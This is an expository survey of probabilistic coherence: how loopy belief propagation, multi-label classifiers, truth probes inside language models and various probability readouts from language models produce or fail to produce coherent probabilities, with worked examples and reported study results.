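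In the first round, the message from Ana to Ben gives yes a weight of 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.1 = 0.633. The weight falls to 0.607 in the message from Ben to Carl and to 0.585 in the message from Carl back to Ana, or odds of 1.41 to 1. The same evidence also returns to Ana in the other direction, through Carl and then Ben. The program multiplies Ana's odds by both messages and gets 2 × 1.41 × 1.41, or about 4 to 1. Her own remark has come back to her and raised her probability to 0.80. Further circuits raise it to 0.84, then 0.86, and it settles at 0.87.

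Weiss found a formula for the error when yes/no variables form a single cycle. As the messages settle, each trip around the cycle changes them by a fixed fraction r of the previous change. If the final belief is b, the correct probability is (b + r(1 − b))/(1 + r). In the example, r is about 0.38, so a belief of 0.87 corrects to 0.667. The error is therefore small when the messages converge quickly. The formula also guarantees that beliefs within the cycle are on the correct side of 0.5, although beliefs about variables attached to the cycle from outside may not be.

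The error can also make a probability too low. If each of the three links favours different votes by 0.9 to 0.1, Ana's evidence for yes comes back to her as evidence for no, and her probability settles at 0.56 instead of 0.667.

Once the messages have settled, the single and pair probabilities agree with each other, but they can still fit no joint distribution. For example, suppose the links favour agreement by 4 to 1 for Ana and Ben and for Ben and Carl, and disagreement by 4 to 1 for Ana and Carl, with no other evidence. These links define a proper joint distribution, in which the three pairs differ with probabilities of about 35%, 35% and 65%. Loopy belief propagation instead returns 20%, 20% and 80%, the impossible numbers from earlier. Pearl had warned that the equilibrium on networks with loops "is not coherent".

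Even so, the method often works well. It is equivalent to the decoding algorithm for turbo codes, a very successful way of correcting transmission errors. In *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference* (1999, posted in 2013), Murphy, Weiss and Jordan compared the probabilities it produced with exact ones on four kinds of network. On three, including one for monitoring patients in intensive care, it always converged and came close to the correct probabilities. On the fourth, a medical network with about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings, it converged in none of the four cases they tried. Nearly every probability alternated between two quite different values, and averaging the two gave poor results.

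The shape of the medical network was only part of the cause. When the researchers replaced its disease probabilities, typically around one in a thousand, with random values between 0 and 1, the algorithm converged to accurate beliefs. Knoll (2022), in *Understanding the Behavior of Belief Propagation*, found that the method performs worse when variables are strongly linked and better when there is strong evidence about individual variables. The voting example fits the finding about links. Its links are weak, with strengths of 0.6 and 0.4, so hardly any evidence remains after a circuit, and Ana's probability settles at 0.669.

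Bouttier, Jardri and Denève (2024), in *Circular Belief Propagation for Approximate Probabilistic Inference*, also reduce the double counting by replacing the all-or-nothing exclusion in step 2 with learned weights that cancel part of the returning evidence. In their experiments, this was far more accurate than the ordinary algorithm. One way to learn the weights requires training on exact answers, which are available only for small or sparsely connected networks, so they also proposed a learning rule that doesn't need them.

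### The difficulty of checking everything

Testing directly whether some distribution fits all the numbers, instead of running the small checks, is an NP-complete problem for arbitrary logical formulas. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) credits this result to work by Georgakopoulos and colleagues in 1988 and Pitowsky in 1991. NP is the class of yes/no problems where every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check quickly. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

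Coherence has short proofs because any coherent list of L probabilities comes from a distribution over at most L + 1 worlds, and anyone given those worlds and their probabilities can check the sums. Finding them is hard. Assigning probability 1 to a formula is coherent exactly when the formula is true in at least one world, so a fast test for coherence would also solve the satisfiability problem quickly.

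A Dutch book proves incoherence, but it may be no easier to check. For three voters, the bettor clearly never pays out more than 2. With many complicated formulas, confirming that a set of bets wins in every world can require searching a vast number of worlds.

### Stricter checks and bounded traders

The Sherali–Adams hierarchy provides a series of tests between pairwise checks and a full test. It requires a valid table for every group of k variables, and these tables must agree wherever the groups overlap. With k = 2, these conditions define the local polytope in which every pair has a table. With k = 3, they rule out the impossible votes of Ana, Ben and Carl, and when k equals the number of variables, the test is exact.

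Probabilities can pass every consistency check on smaller groups of variables and still fit no joint distribution over all of them. Suppose each pair of five voters differs with probability 2/3. Any four of the voters could behave this way by splitting two against two at random, so every check on up to four voters succeeds. But five voters can produce at most six differing pairs, by splitting three against two. The probabilities for the ten pairs can therefore sum to at most 6, and here they sum to 6.67.

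The computation required rises steeply with k. A hundred variables have 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 17 trillion groups of ten. Sontag and colleagues reported in 2012 that even checking all triples was too slow for models of moderate size. They instead searched for the cycles that cause problems and added constraints only for those.

Dragonevskiy restates the idea in terms of a trader who can bet on at most k statements at once, chosen from groups that a known logical rule connects. The largest profit this trader can guarantee equals the largest violation of coherence within any such group, so the trader has no sure profit exactly when every group is coherent on its own. The size of a violation is how far at least one probability in the group must move to make the group coherent. For a fixed k, a program can check this in polynomial time, and raising k may reveal more violations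 but never hides any.

Dragonevskiy notes that the geometry behind this theorem is standard and presents the link between traders and levels as the new part. The link is loose because a trader can bet only on statements that have a price. One example is a ring of 101 voters in which each is certain to differ from the next. This is impossible because the number of changes round a ring must be even. A trader who can bet only on the 101 statements that neighbours differ needs all of them to make a sure profit. The Sherali–Adams check detects the impossibility with just k = 3, because it must also fill in tables for voters who are not neighbours. If the first voter differs from the second and the second from the third, the first and third must agree, and repeating this step leads to a contradiction.

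Dragonevskiy also calls the level a model passes its degree of "understanding", and argues that any system with limited computing power can be coherent only up to some level. The theorem does not imply this. A program that picks one world and gives each formula the value 1 if it is true there and 0 otherwise is fully coherent and needs little computation, though it may be badly wrong. What is hard is checking an arbitrary list of probabilities, or making one coherent without giving up what it gets right. (Dragonevskiy also trained language models against such traders, a method that belongs with the other repairs.)

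### Pairwise checks on AI models

Many tests of AI systems examine small groups of answers. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's probabilities for two statements, and for the conditional that connects them, could come from one joint distribution. The paper acknowledges that passing this test on every pair of statements would not show that a single distribution fits all the model's beliefs.

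The same gap affects programs that collect claims from many documents, for instance to write a report on an accident. In *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026) point out that most fact-checking methods examine claims one at a time or in pairs. They prove that for any N of at least 3 there is a set of N(N − 1)/2 claims that is consistent in every pair but inconsistent as a whole. One such set, for N = 3, consists of the claims that Ana and Ben voted differently, that Ben and Carl did, and that Ana and Carl did. They also describe rings of claims like the one with 101 voters, where changing any single claim from "same" to "different" makes a consistent set inconsistent.

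Conditional probabilities can hide a contradiction even between two variables. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* (2026) proves this for models that predict missing entries in tables of data. Suppose such a model gives a patient a 50% chance of having condition A and a 50% chance of having condition B. It puts A at 90% if the patient has B and 10% if not, but puts B at 50% whether or not the patient has A. The conditional probabilities for each condition average to 50%, which matches the model's original estimates. But the probability of having both is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 when calculated from B, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 when calculated from A.

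If any small group of probabilities fails a coherence check, the full list is incoherent, but passing every check proves the full list coherent only in special cases, such as when the tested pairs link the statements in a tree. For 100 statements with no logical connections, an evaluator can ask for the full joint probability table for each of 99 pairs that form a tree, and pairwise checks will show whether those answers are coherent. This leaves 4,851 pairs untested, and asking about any of them creates a cycle, so passing the pairwise checks would no longer guarantee coherence.

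## Confidence scores from classifiers and from internal activations

Loopy belief propagation starts from a proper joint distribution and loses coherence during the calculation, whereas most neural networks have no joint distribution to start from. They produce one score per label or statement, and whether those scores are coherent depends on the last step of the calculation and on what the network learned in training.

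### Softmax and sigmoid scores

A classifier is a program that assigns labels to an input such as a picture. A neural classifier first calculates a raw score for each label, which can be any number. It then converts the raw scores to values between 0 and 1, usually with one of two functions.

Softmax raises e to the power of each raw score and divides each result by their total. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "dog", "cat" and "horse" become 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing by 11.11 gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The outputs always sum to 1, so they are coherent as long as exactly one label is true. Softmax can't test whether that condition holds, so a network given a picture of a toaster still assigns the three animals probabilities that sum to 1.

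Softmax does not suit labels that can be true together. "Dog" and "animal" are both true of a dog, but softmax cannot give both of them more than 0.5. Networks with overlapping labels therefore usually apply a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z), to each raw score z separately. The sigmoid converts log-odds to a probability, so applying it treats the raw score as log-odds.

A sigmoid converts each label's raw score to a probability separately. If the raw scores are 1.4 for "dog" and 0.8 for "animal", the network gives "dog" 0.80 and "animal" 0.69. These probabilities are incoherent because every dog is an animal, so "animal" should be at least as probable as "dog". Such reversals can happen even if every dog in the training data also has the label "animal". For a picture of a dog, both probabilities should be close to 1, and a small error in either can put them in the wrong order.

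*Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of failure. A hierarchy violation occurs whenever a subclass scores higher than the class that contains it. A logical violation occurs when the final yes/no labels contradict each other, so it also depends on the threshold for a "yes". The network above labels the picture both "dog" and "animal" at a threshold of 0.5, but only "dog" at 0.75.

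The same rule about order applies to medical forecasts, since a patient's risk of falling ill within five years cannot be lower than the risk within two. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) describes models whose predictions broke this rule for some patients.

### Training with a maximum

In *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks*, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2020) propose a final layer that gives each class the highest score among itself and all its subclasses. In the example, "animal" rises from 0.69 to 0.80 because one of its subclasses scores 0.80. An engineer could add this layer to a trained network, but the researchers train the network with it in place, which requires changing the loss.

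Suppose the picture shows a cat, and the network gives "dog" 0.3 and "animal" 0.1. The layer raises "animal" to 0.3 to match "dog". The correct answers are no for "dog" and yes for "animal", so the standard loss is −ln(1 − 0.3) − ln(0.3). Both terms depend only on the "dog" score, and the derivative with respect to that score is 1/0.7 − 1/0.3, or about −1.9. Training therefore raises the "dog" score, although there is no dog, and leaves the network's own "animal" score at 0.1.

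The modified loss fixes this by taking the maximum, for a class that is truly present, only over subclasses that are also truly present. For the cat picture, the loss equals −ln(1 − 0.3) − ln(0.1). Its derivatives are about 1.4 for "dog" and −10 for "animal", so training now lowers the "dog" score and raises the "animal" score. The change matters more in deep hierarchies. If a wrong label falls under ten correct broader classes and has the highest score in the hierarchy, the standard loss lowers that score only if it is already above 10/11, or about 0.91.

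If the network is trained with the layer, it can learn to leave its own "animal" score low for dogs, because the layer will use the "dog" score instead. The researchers demonstrated this with points in two rectangles, where the broad class covered both rectangles and the subclass covered only the smaller one. The network used the subclass score to recognise the broad class at every point of the smaller rectangle when the rectangles were apart, and at none when the smaller rectangle lay inside the larger. A network cannot learn to do this if the layer is added only after training.

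On eight data sets about gene function, the researchers compared three versions of a network by the area under the precision–recall curve, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. The average was 0.225 with a correction added after training, 0.237 with the layer and the standard loss, and 0.241 with the layer and the modified loss. The gain from 0.225 to 0.237 may be partly due to the direction of the correction, because the one added after training lowered the subclass scores, whereas the layer raises the scores of the broader classes.

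### What the maximum guarantees

The layer guarantees that no subclass scores higher than a class that contains it. If the labels have no other logical connections, this makes the scores fully coherent, because a probability distribution over possible worlds can reproduce them. We can construct this distribution by picking a threshold uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and counting every label with a higher score as true. No threshold makes "dog" true and "animal" false, so each threshold gives a possible world. A label with a score of 0.8 is true for 80% of thresholds, so its probability equals its score.

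The guarantee fails when labels exclude each other. Suppose each picture shows at most one animal, and the network gives "dog" 0.4, "cat" 0.4 and "animal" 0.3. The layer raises "animal" to 0.4, but coherence requires at least 0.8, the sum of the scores for "dog" and "cat".

When every input belongs to exactly one of the most specific classes, a network can satisfy both order and additivity by applying softmax to those classes and adding up their probabilities to get the probability of each broader class. This doesn't work for genes, which can have several functions at once.

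Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz extended their method in 2021 to rules such as "if a scan shows the abdomen but neither its middle nor its upper part, it shows the lower part". The extended layer finds the smallest set of labels that includes the network's original predictions and satisfies all the rules.

### How often classifiers contradict themselves

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) gives 243 such rules for 22 driving videos in which each box around a road user or traffic light can have any combination of 41 labels. One rule is that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. About five million of the roughly 2.2 trillion possible combinations satisfy the rules.

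The researchers trained six video models without the rules. Over 90% of the models' predictions broke at least one rule at every threshold tested, from 0.1 to 0.9. Some of these predictions probably lacked required labels rather than containing contradictory ones. Two of the rules require a box to have certain labels, such as at least one for a road user or traffic light, so an empty prediction breaks them. This may explain why the violation rate reached 99% at the highest threshold, where models assign the fewest labels.

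Better models did not always break fewer rules, and nearly every prediction from the best model broke at least one. When the researchers built the rules into both that model's loss and its output, violations fell to zero, but average precision rose only from 30.8 to 31.8 out of 100.

Later work has reduced the memory needed to train driving systems with fuzzy-logic losses. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a method by Stoian and colleagues that stores the constraints more compactly, which cuts memory use from over 100 GiB to less than 25 GiB.

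More recently, Tan, Qing and Gong (2025), in *The LLM Bottleneck*, tested models that combine vision and language on roughly one million multiple-choice questions, each with four options from the same level of a classification. For a plant, the models had to identify the species, genus, family and so on in separate questions. The table shows how often they named the species correctly and how often they were right at every level. OpenCLIP and BioCLIP2 choose the label that best matches the picture, and BioCLIP2 specialises in biology.

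| Model | Plants: species | Plants: all six levels | Birds: species | Birds: all four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.0% | 35.5% | 87.3% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 55.0% | 32.8% | 75.0% | 66.4% |
| OpenCLIP | 28.1% | 0.2% | 80.4% | 4.3% |
| BioCLIP2 | 95.3% | 37.9% | 92.9% | 55.8% |

A model's answers are inconsistent if it names the right species but the wrong family, because each species belongs to only one family. BioCLIP2 made this mistake, or a similar one at another taxonomic level, for 60% of the plants whose species it recognised. The results cover only the models' chosen answers, so they show logical violations but not how far apart the underlying scores were. The models tested are no longer the latest.

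Tan and colleagues traced the problem to the language component in the open models that combine vision and language. Simple classifiers could recover the levels from the models' internal representation of the picture, so the visual information was present. The language component lacked knowledge of which group belongs to which, but including the complete classification of the birds in the prompt did not solve the problem.

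Accuracy at every level doesn't distinguish contradictions from ordinary mistakes, since a model that consistently describes the wrong bird also fails. *Hierarchy-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) therefore also reports how often the predicted labels form a path that does not exist in the classification. *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* (2026) separates the two by controlling for accuracy at the most specific level. Training a model to reason through the hierarchy still improved its consistency at the levels above.

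### Looking for truth inside a language model

A language model turns a text into long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. Besides asking the model for a probability or reading one from its output, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that uses activations to score whether a statement is true. Most probes need examples that people have labelled true or false. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to train a probe without labels by using coherence as the training signal.

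Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average activation of all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and does the same for the "no" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then multiplies the activations by learned weights, adds them up and applies a sigmoid. If p₁ is the score for "yes" and p₂ the score for "no", the loss for the pair is

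(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)².

The first term enforces the complement rule, but on its own it would allow the probe to output 0.5 for every text. The second term gives that output a penalty of 0.25, and gives outputs of 1 and 0 no penalty. On its own, the second term would allow 0 for both texts, which the first term penalises by 1.

Because of the second term, a probe that gives both texts the same score minimises its loss at 0.4 and 0.4, where the loss is 0.20. An undecided probe therefore gets a lower loss by breaking the complement rule than by obeying it. More generally, the loss penalises uncertainty even when uncertainty is justified, so the probe's scores need not be calibrated.

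To answer a question, the method averages p₁ and 1 − p₂. Swapping p₁ and p₂ leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss does not determine whether a high average means "yes" or "no". The researchers therefore scored each probe under whichever reading was more accurate. On ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. Putting wrong answers in the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not lower the probe's.

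### Other features that satisfy the rule

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss cannot single out truth. For any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe has a loss of exactly zero if it gives "yes" 1 and "no" 0 for questions with the property, and the reverse for all others. They also proved that flipping a probe's answers to any set of questions leaves the loss unchanged, once the loss is corrected for its bias towards low scores.

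These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a probe of this simple form can express them. The researchers therefore ran experiments in which they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to chance (50%), and many of the probes distinguished the two words perfectly instead.

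In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned what a character named Alice thought of the film. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review, though they may have detected only whether her "positive" or "negative" matched the label at the end of the text. In a third test, Alice gave wrong answers whenever the topic was a company, and nearly half the probes also gave wrong answers on new texts about companies.

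The researchers also compared the method with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most and ignores the complement rule. The two methods agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict. This suggests the probes mostly pick up the most prominent difference between the paired texts. That difference is sometimes truth, which would explain the good results in 2022.

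Adding more logical rules would exclude some of these features, such as "ends in Banana", which does not follow the rules for "and" and "or". But a probe whose outputs matched what is true in some other possible world would obey every rule of logic, because every world is a corner of the coherent set. Farquhar and colleagues expect other people's beliefs to cause similar trouble, since these beliefs are often roughly coherent and a language model needs to represent them to predict what people write.

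### When a representation counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that coherence is one of four requirements for calling something inside a model a belief. All four are matters of degree:

- Accuracy: the representation should be mostly right about subjects where the model ought to know the answer.
- Coherence: it should roughly obey the rules of probability, extend to combinations of statements, and stay the same when a statement is reworded.
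- Uniformity: the same way of reading it should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model should rely on it to produce its output.

They argue for several requirements because each is too weak alone. Features such as truth in another possible world, "believed by most Westerners" and "true and easily verifiable" could all pass a coherence test, they note. Accuracy has a similar weakness, because many features coincide with truth on any list of settled facts. In earlier work, they tested probes that other researchers had trained for accuracy on sentences without negations. On one set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the set included sentences with "not".

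The requirements also compensate for each other's limits. Nobody can check a model's accuracy on whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but researchers can check its coherence by testing whether its probabilities for "even" and "odd" sum to 1. The use requirement excludes features that are present in the activations but do not affect what the model writes. Researchers can test for use by changing the activations and observing the output.

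### Probes with three values

Some statements are neither true nor false as far as a model could know. In September 2026, *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* tested probes that divide a total of 1 among "true", "false" and "neither". The statements were about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Those in the "neither" category included invented names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". The researchers used labelled examples to train probes on 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

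They then took a statement P that a model believed and a statement x that it did not reject, and had a second probe score the text "Given x, P". They defined the correct value of this conditional as "neither" if x is false, and as the value of P otherwise.

Three sets of scores, for P, x and the conditional, are coherent if a single table of probabilities for the nine combinations of values can produce them all. The researchers proved that such a table exists exactly when four conditions hold. The last column gives the lowest and highest share of pairs that broke each condition, across the 36 combinations of model and subject.

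| Condition | Reason | Pairs that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| The conditional is no more likely to be true than P is | It is true only if P is true | 2–13% |
| The conditional is no more likely to be false than P is | It is false only if P is false | 45–94% |
| The conditional is at least as likely to be "neither" as x is to be false | It is "neither" whenever x is false | 3–32% |
| The probability that the conditional is "neither" is at most that of P being "neither" plus that of x being false | It is "neither" only in these two cases | 68–97% |

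At most 0.206% of the pairs in any combination of model and subject met all four conditions, and in many combinations none did. This is probably because the conditions allow only a narrow range of scores when beliefs are firm. Suppose P has probabilities of 0.98 for true, 0.01 for false and 0.01 for "neither", and x has a probability of 0.02 of being false. The last two conditions then require the conditional's score for "neither" to be between 0.02 and 0.03, and the second requires its score for "false" to be at most 0.01. In every combination, at least 98% of the pairs fell outside the required range for "neither", usually because the score was too high.

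The wording may contribute, because x comes first in "Given x, P", which can change the model's representation of P even if the two statements are unrelated. The researchers saw a similar effect with "and", where "x and P" and "P and x" received different probabilities. This difference violates Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that rewording should not matter.

The conditions also depend on the study's definition of a conditional. Under the ordinary rules of probability, evidence can raise the probability of P from 0.6 to 0.9, but any increase violates the first condition. So the low rate of exact coherence doesn't show that the models' ordinary conditional probabilities are incoherent.

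Most violations were moderate. To make a typical pair coherent, the nine scores had to change by 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for words. These figures are medians of a root-mean-square change, which gives large changes extra weight, but a single score may still need to change by more than the figure given. Some models did much worse on particular conditions. For word meanings, a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model broke the fourth condition in 94% of pairs, by an average of 32 points.

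The study also offers some evidence that the probes' scores are related to how models behave. The researchers call a belief stable if its probability stays above a threshold given most of the other statements that the model does not reject. They matched beliefs with nearly equal probabilities and challenged the model's answers with remarks such as "I'm not convinced". The less stable beliefs shifted more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations, although the difference was statistically clear in only 11. This is a correlation, so it doesn't establish that the models use what the probes measure.

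## Ways of reading a probability out of a language model

Probes need access to a model's activations, so most studies take a probability from the model's output instead. A procedure for doing this is called a readout. Different readouts can give very different numbers for the same answer. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) asked a Mistral model who won season 16 of the television contest Dancing with the Stars, and it named the wrong person. When they asked how confident it was, the figure averaged 96% over several wordings, but when they asked whether the answer was true or false, the probability of "True" averaged 7%.

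### Five readouts

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program picks one. The program always picks the most probable token when a setting called the temperature is 0, and picks less probable tokens more often as the temperature rises.

The simplest method asks the model a yes/no question and reads the probabilities it assigns to the first token of the answer. Suppose the model gives "yes" 0.45 and "no" 0.15, and spreads the remaining 0.40 over other tokens. The usual procedure divides 0.45 by the total for "yes" and "no", 0.60, to get 0.75. This normalisation ignores answers that begin with other tokens. If "Correct" had a probability of 0.30, counting it as a yes would raise the result to 0.83. If "Incorrect" had that probability instead, counting it as a no would lower the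 result to 0.50. Normalisation also makes "yes" and "no" sum to 1 for any single question, so testing the complement rule requires separate questions about a statement and its negation.

Other faults in this readout are harder to notice. Dragonevskiy had to discard a first round of measurements because the letter for one answer option matched the first token of the Russian word for "true". This reversed the answers, even though the expected tokens had most of the probability.

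A second readout lets the model propose an answer and then asks whether that answer is correct. The score is P(True)/(P(True) + P(False)). This suits open questions, where the answer could begin with almost any token. But it compares "True" only with "False", not with rival answers, so two incompatible answers can both score close to 1. (A repair described later normalises against the alternatives.)

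Users can also ask any chatbot to state a probability. The model writes the number as text, and models tend to repeat a few values. In *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026), 70% of the 960 probabilities stated by the open model Qwen3.8-27B were either 0.05 or 0.95. The stated confidence also depends on the format requested. Xia and colleagues asked for confidence on scales from 0 to 1, from 0 to 100% and from 0 to 10, and in phrases such as "almost certain". For one answer from GPT-4o, the results ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. Stated confidence can also be high for several competing answers. The Mistral model stated at least 0.85 for each of drama, rap and rock as the genre of *Amen*, which is a situation comedy.

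The fourth readout comes from asking the model the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. If 12 of 16 answers name the same city, that city scores 0.75. Usually another language model groups answers that mean the same thing, and its mistakes affect the score. The shares of all the different answers sum to 1 by construction. They measure how often the model gives each answer, which may not match how strongly the model believes that answer. At temperature 0 every answer is the same, so it scores 1 however unsure the model is. At temperature 0.5 sampling squares the token probabilities and rescales them, so a one-token answer with probability 0.6 and only one alternative appears about 69% of the time.

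Finally, some models, called typed-decision models, return a probability instead of text. The company TypeSafe introduced one such model, Jev, in September 2026. Jev answers a yes/no question with a single probability and a multiple-choice question with a probability for each option. TypeSafe describes the training as reinforcement learning (training by reward) for calibrated decisions, but has not published the architecture, so outsiders cannot tell how the model arrives at its numbers. The multiple-choice probabilities always sum to 1 because they are relative to the options listed, but the probabilities from separate yes/no questions about the same options may not.

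### Ten linked questions for Jev and Qwen

Li and colleagues tested Jev and Qwen3.8-27B on 160 items, each with three possible labels, of which exactly one applies. For 100 items, the systems judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For the other 60, they judged whether passages from a medical paper support the answer "yes" to a research question, support "no" or are inconclusive.

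The researchers asked ten questions about each item. For each of the three labels, they asked whether it applies, whether it does not apply, and whether one of the other two applies. In the tenth question, they asked which label applies. They could check the answers against each other without knowing the right label. They read Qwen's probabilities from the first token and, for the first two kinds of question, also had Qwen state them as numbers.

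| | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of P(X) + P(not X) from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs more than 0.1 away from 1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with both answers below 0.5 (of 480) | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| Pairs with both answers above 0.5 (of 480) | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Average sum for the three labels | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |

If a single distribution produced all the answers about an item, the probabilities of its three labels would average 1/3. Jev's averaged 0.38, for a sum of 1.14, which Kato used as evidence of miscalibration. The sum was above 1 for 159 of the 160 items. This upward bias also explains most of Jev's tendency to accept both a statement and its negation. A complement test includes the bias once, while a sum over three labels includes it three times, so a system can do well on complements and noticeably worse on three-way choices.

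Random variation explains little of the complement violations. Jev's answers changed slightly when the researchers repeated a request, but this variation alone would produce an average violation of only 0.013. The violations were largest for intermediate probabilities. They averaged 0.142 for labels that Jev gave a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.018 for labels that it gave at most 0.1 or at least 0.9.

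Qwen's first-token readout had a different problem. It rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. For the label "entailment", which means that the second sentence follows from the first, the readout gave an average probability of 0.11. The negation should therefore have received 0.89, but it received only 0.42. The word "not" was not the main cause, since the readout gave even lower probabilities to "the label is either neutral or contradiction" and similar statements. Probability lost to other tokens was not the main cause either. The answer tokens typically had 97% of the total probability, and excluding pairs where they had less than 80% for either statement barely changed the result. More probability was lost on the "either/or" questions, where the answer tokens had less than 80% in 29.8% of cases.

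Some coherence scores would not detect this kind of failure. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, examine a score that counts only sums above 1 as incoherent. They applied it to four small models that had to judge whether a set of premises proves a statement or its negation. Qwen2.5-3B ranked as the most coherent, although its probabilities for the two summed to only 0.115 on average. Answering "no" to both is correct when the premises prove neither, but the model also failed to choose between the statement and its negation in over 90% of the cases where the premises did prove one of them.

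When Qwen3.8-27B stated its probabilities as text, the average violation fell from 0.293 to 0.122, and the errors leaned towards accepting both statements instead of rejecting both. Because the model was the same, the 0.293 partly reflects how the probabilities were read out. Errors above 0.1 were less common in the stated probabilities than in Jev's, but they were large when they occurred.

A confident system can look coherent because probabilities near 0 and 1 leave less room for error. Li and colleagues therefore also compared Jev and Qwen's first token on the 253 pairs where both gave "the label is X" similar probabilities. The average violation was still smaller for Jev, at 0.028 compared with 0.257 for Qwen. Coherence alone doesn't make a system useful, since one that always answered 1/3 for a label and 2/3 for its negation would be perfectly coherent but useless. Jev was also somewhat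 more accurate, ranking the reference label highest on 63.8% of items, compared with 56.3% for Qwen.

The study compares Jev with only one language model, which ran with its reasoning mode off. It also uses one wording for each kind of question, and wording may account for some of Jev's violations. With three labels, "not X" and "either Y or Z" mean the same thing, but Jev's probabilities for them differed by 0.060 on average, about as much as its complement violation. Its yes/no and multiple-choice probabilities for the same label differed by 0.091.

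### Scores that stay near 1

A readout that hardly varies can pass many coherence tests. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) compared stated confidence, the normalised probability of "True" and agreement among 16 sampled answers. Its main experiments used Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, which reasons before it answers.

One test used two-step questions, such as "Where was the director of this film born?" A second version of each question supplied the answer to the first step, here the director's name. Answering the full question correctly requires getting both steps right, so the researchers reasoned that a model should never be more confident about it than about the one-step version. The sampling readout broke this rule on 31.0% of questions, while the scores that stayed near 1 broke it on 4.9%.

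The lower rate is not a sign of coherence, because if both questions score 1, neither scores higher and the rule holds automatically. In another test, the researchers took 1,500 factual questions and, for each one, added up the scores of all the different answers the model had given. The totals should have been 1, but they were off by an average of 5.1 for stated confidence and 4.1 for "True". Six incompatible answers that each score close to 1 would produce an error of about 5. This test can't reveal errors in sampling, because the shares always sum to 1.

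Some of the 31% may not be contradictions. Suppose a model assigns nearly full probability to the director being Jones and to Jones having been born in Paris, so it can be very confident in "Paris". If the shorter question states that the director is Smith, and the model has no reliable information about Smith's birthplace, its confidence can reasonably fall. The rule is valid only when the model would have given the correct first answer itself, which the test does not require. Chance also contributes, because two shares based on 16 answers each will often differ slightly even if the underlying frequencies are equal.

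Matta and colleagues also point out that a violation found by sampling may mean either that the model's beliefs are incoherent or that the frequency of its answers does not reflect them. They argue that in either case, nobody should use the numbers as probabilities.

They also argue that calibration does not test coherence. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly, and a readout gives every answer a confidence of 0.4. The calibration error is zero, but if the model gives six different answers to one question over repeated attempts, their confidences sum to 2.4. This is compatible with Kato's result that calibration implies coherence on average, because the readout is calibrated only when answers are weighted by how often the model gives them. If an evaluator asked about all six answers equally often, at most one in six could be right, and 0.4 would be far too high.

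Calibration also depends on which questions the evaluator includes. Suppose a model always reports a confidence of 0.4 but is right 10% of the time on one topic and 70% on another. Its confidence is badly wrong on both topics, but if the test has equally many questions on each, the errors cancel and the model is calibrated overall.

The constant readout supports this argument better than the experiment does. In the main experiment by Matta and colleagues, stated confidence and the "True" readout had typical calibration errors of 78 and 70 percentage points, although the paper describes widely used readouts as apparently well calibrated. These two readouts did look consistent. Sampling had a much smaller calibration error, 25 points, but many more violations of the implication rule. Xia and colleagues found a similar mismatch across nine models. The normalised probability of "True" was the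 best of five readouts at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but rewording the prompt could change it by about 0.5.

### One statement in two styles

One reason for such disagreements is that language models first learn to predict text. Dragonevskiy proves that even a perfect predictor can give the same statement different probabilities in different styles of prompt.

Suppose half of the training text comes from an author who always claims that coffee is healthy, and half from an author who always denies it. The first writes formally 80% of the time, and the second 20%. A formal passage then has an 80% chance of coming from the first author. A perfect predictor therefore gives "coffee is healthy" a probability of 0.8 after a formal prompt and 0.2 after an informal one.

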